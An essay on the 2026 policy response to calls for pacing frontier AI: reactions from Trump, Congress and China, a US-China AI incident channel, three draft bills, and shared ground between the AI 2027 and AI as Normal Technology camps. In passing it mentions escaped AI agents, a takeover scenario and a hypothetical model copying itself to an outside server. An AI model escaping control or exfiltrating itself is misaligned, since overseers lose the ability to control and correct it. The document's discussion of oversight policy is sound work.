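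AI stocks fell sharply on the Monday after the essay, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so the essay seems unlikely to have been advertising. Sceptics have a stronger argument from Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because a rule that slows everybody equally protects whoever is ahead. But a commercial interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. American CFC producers also had commercial reasons for wanting an international limit.

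Others thought the appeal might be sincere but useless. In TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article that shares its title with the employees' statement, the security consultant John Strand says he had been inclined to see the calls as performative, but concluded that it hardly mattered whether they were. The United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going, he argues, and one side will slow down only if it believes the other will. Strand compares the moment to 1950, when the physicist Leo Szilard, wanting to show people where the arms race was heading, described a bomb that could make the Earth uninhabitable. The rival powers did eventually negotiate limits, though the first major ones came more than a decade later.

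### Trump, Congress and Beijing

President Trump answered Amodei on Sunday, 13 September, during a golf tournament in Ireland. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". The first claim denies the danger, so evidence about misalignment could weaken it. The second would give even someone who thought the danger was large a reason to keep going, if they believed China would not slow down, and only evidence about China could weaken that argument.

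Neither Trump nor Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended having no rules at all. Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails". Johnson wanted "some guardrails" without losing the lead over China, and proposed a meeting of the industry's leaders. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments told the executives that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not asked for a halt.

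Congress was divided and inactive in mid-September. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, complained that its Republican leaders were letting members go home for the last part of the month.

The Chinese government objected to Amodei's terms. He had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of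 global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Guo also called for all parties to develop AI openly and "for good and for all".

None of this shows that Chinese officials think AI is safe. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also cut off China's access to the most advanced computing power. The chip restrictions might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they also give China less reason to join a slowdown.

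Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI, and talks on the subject by November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump had dismissed the warnings less than two weeks earlier, but he gave up very little by agreeing to talk. A channel for incidents is useful even to a president who thinks extinction is a fantasy, because a runaway AI agent that looks like a foreign attack could start a real conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, without settling their other disagreements.

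### What had changed by December

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months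 to start, but Amodei's fear about the internet was for the next six to twelve months.

None of the three had become law. A bill needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and it has to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when a Congress ends in January. A society can act without unanimity, but it needs the agreement of the people who can block action. Trump, for example, could stop a measure that most members of Congress supported.

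The September warnings had moved AI from open letters into draft laws and diplomatic talks within three months. That was faster than the response to ozone depletion, where thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty, but still slow for people who expect dangerous systems within a year. Coxon deserves only part of the credit, because escaped AI agents had already alarmed politicians over the summer and voters were angry about data centres before a midterm election.

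Supporters of the three proposals don't have to agree about extinction either. A senator who worries only about cyberattacks has reason to want evaluators inside the companies, and a senator who also worries about human extinction has a stronger reason to want them there.

### Opponents who want the same rules

Two groups of researchers with opposite expectations about AI have tried writing down what they both want. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and, in the darker of its two endings, kills nearly everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%. That same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades while people stay in control.

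In November 2025 authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that people should not yet let AI make important decisions or run critical systems. They supported transparency, audits and incident reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to employ enough experts to understand what the companies are doing. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve AI at explosive speed, and that governments should watch for this.

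People could sign without changing their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Audits and reports are a small burden compared with a halt, so even a very low probability would justify them, and they also help against fraud, discrimination and ordinary accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted policies of this kind since 2024, and someone who puts the probability at 70% also has reason to want them.

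The agreement leaves out the most burdensome measures. Kokotajlo signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development. The joint article couldn't settle that disagreement and didn't claim to.

Policies described as low-regret can still be controversial. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, recommends better verification technology and preparation for international talks, which both sides of the debate could accept. It also recommends extending the American lead over China to buy time and increase leverage in negotiations. A Chinese negotiator would object to that, as would anyone who thinks the AI race itself is the main danger.

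People who support the same rule for different reasons may also disagree about how to act on its results. Suppose an auditor reports that a model has copied itself onto an outside server. Kokotajlo might want the company to stop training stronger models, while Narayanan and Kapoor might want it to fix its security and carry on. They would again be arguing about the size of the risk, but with an audit report that neither side would otherwise have had.
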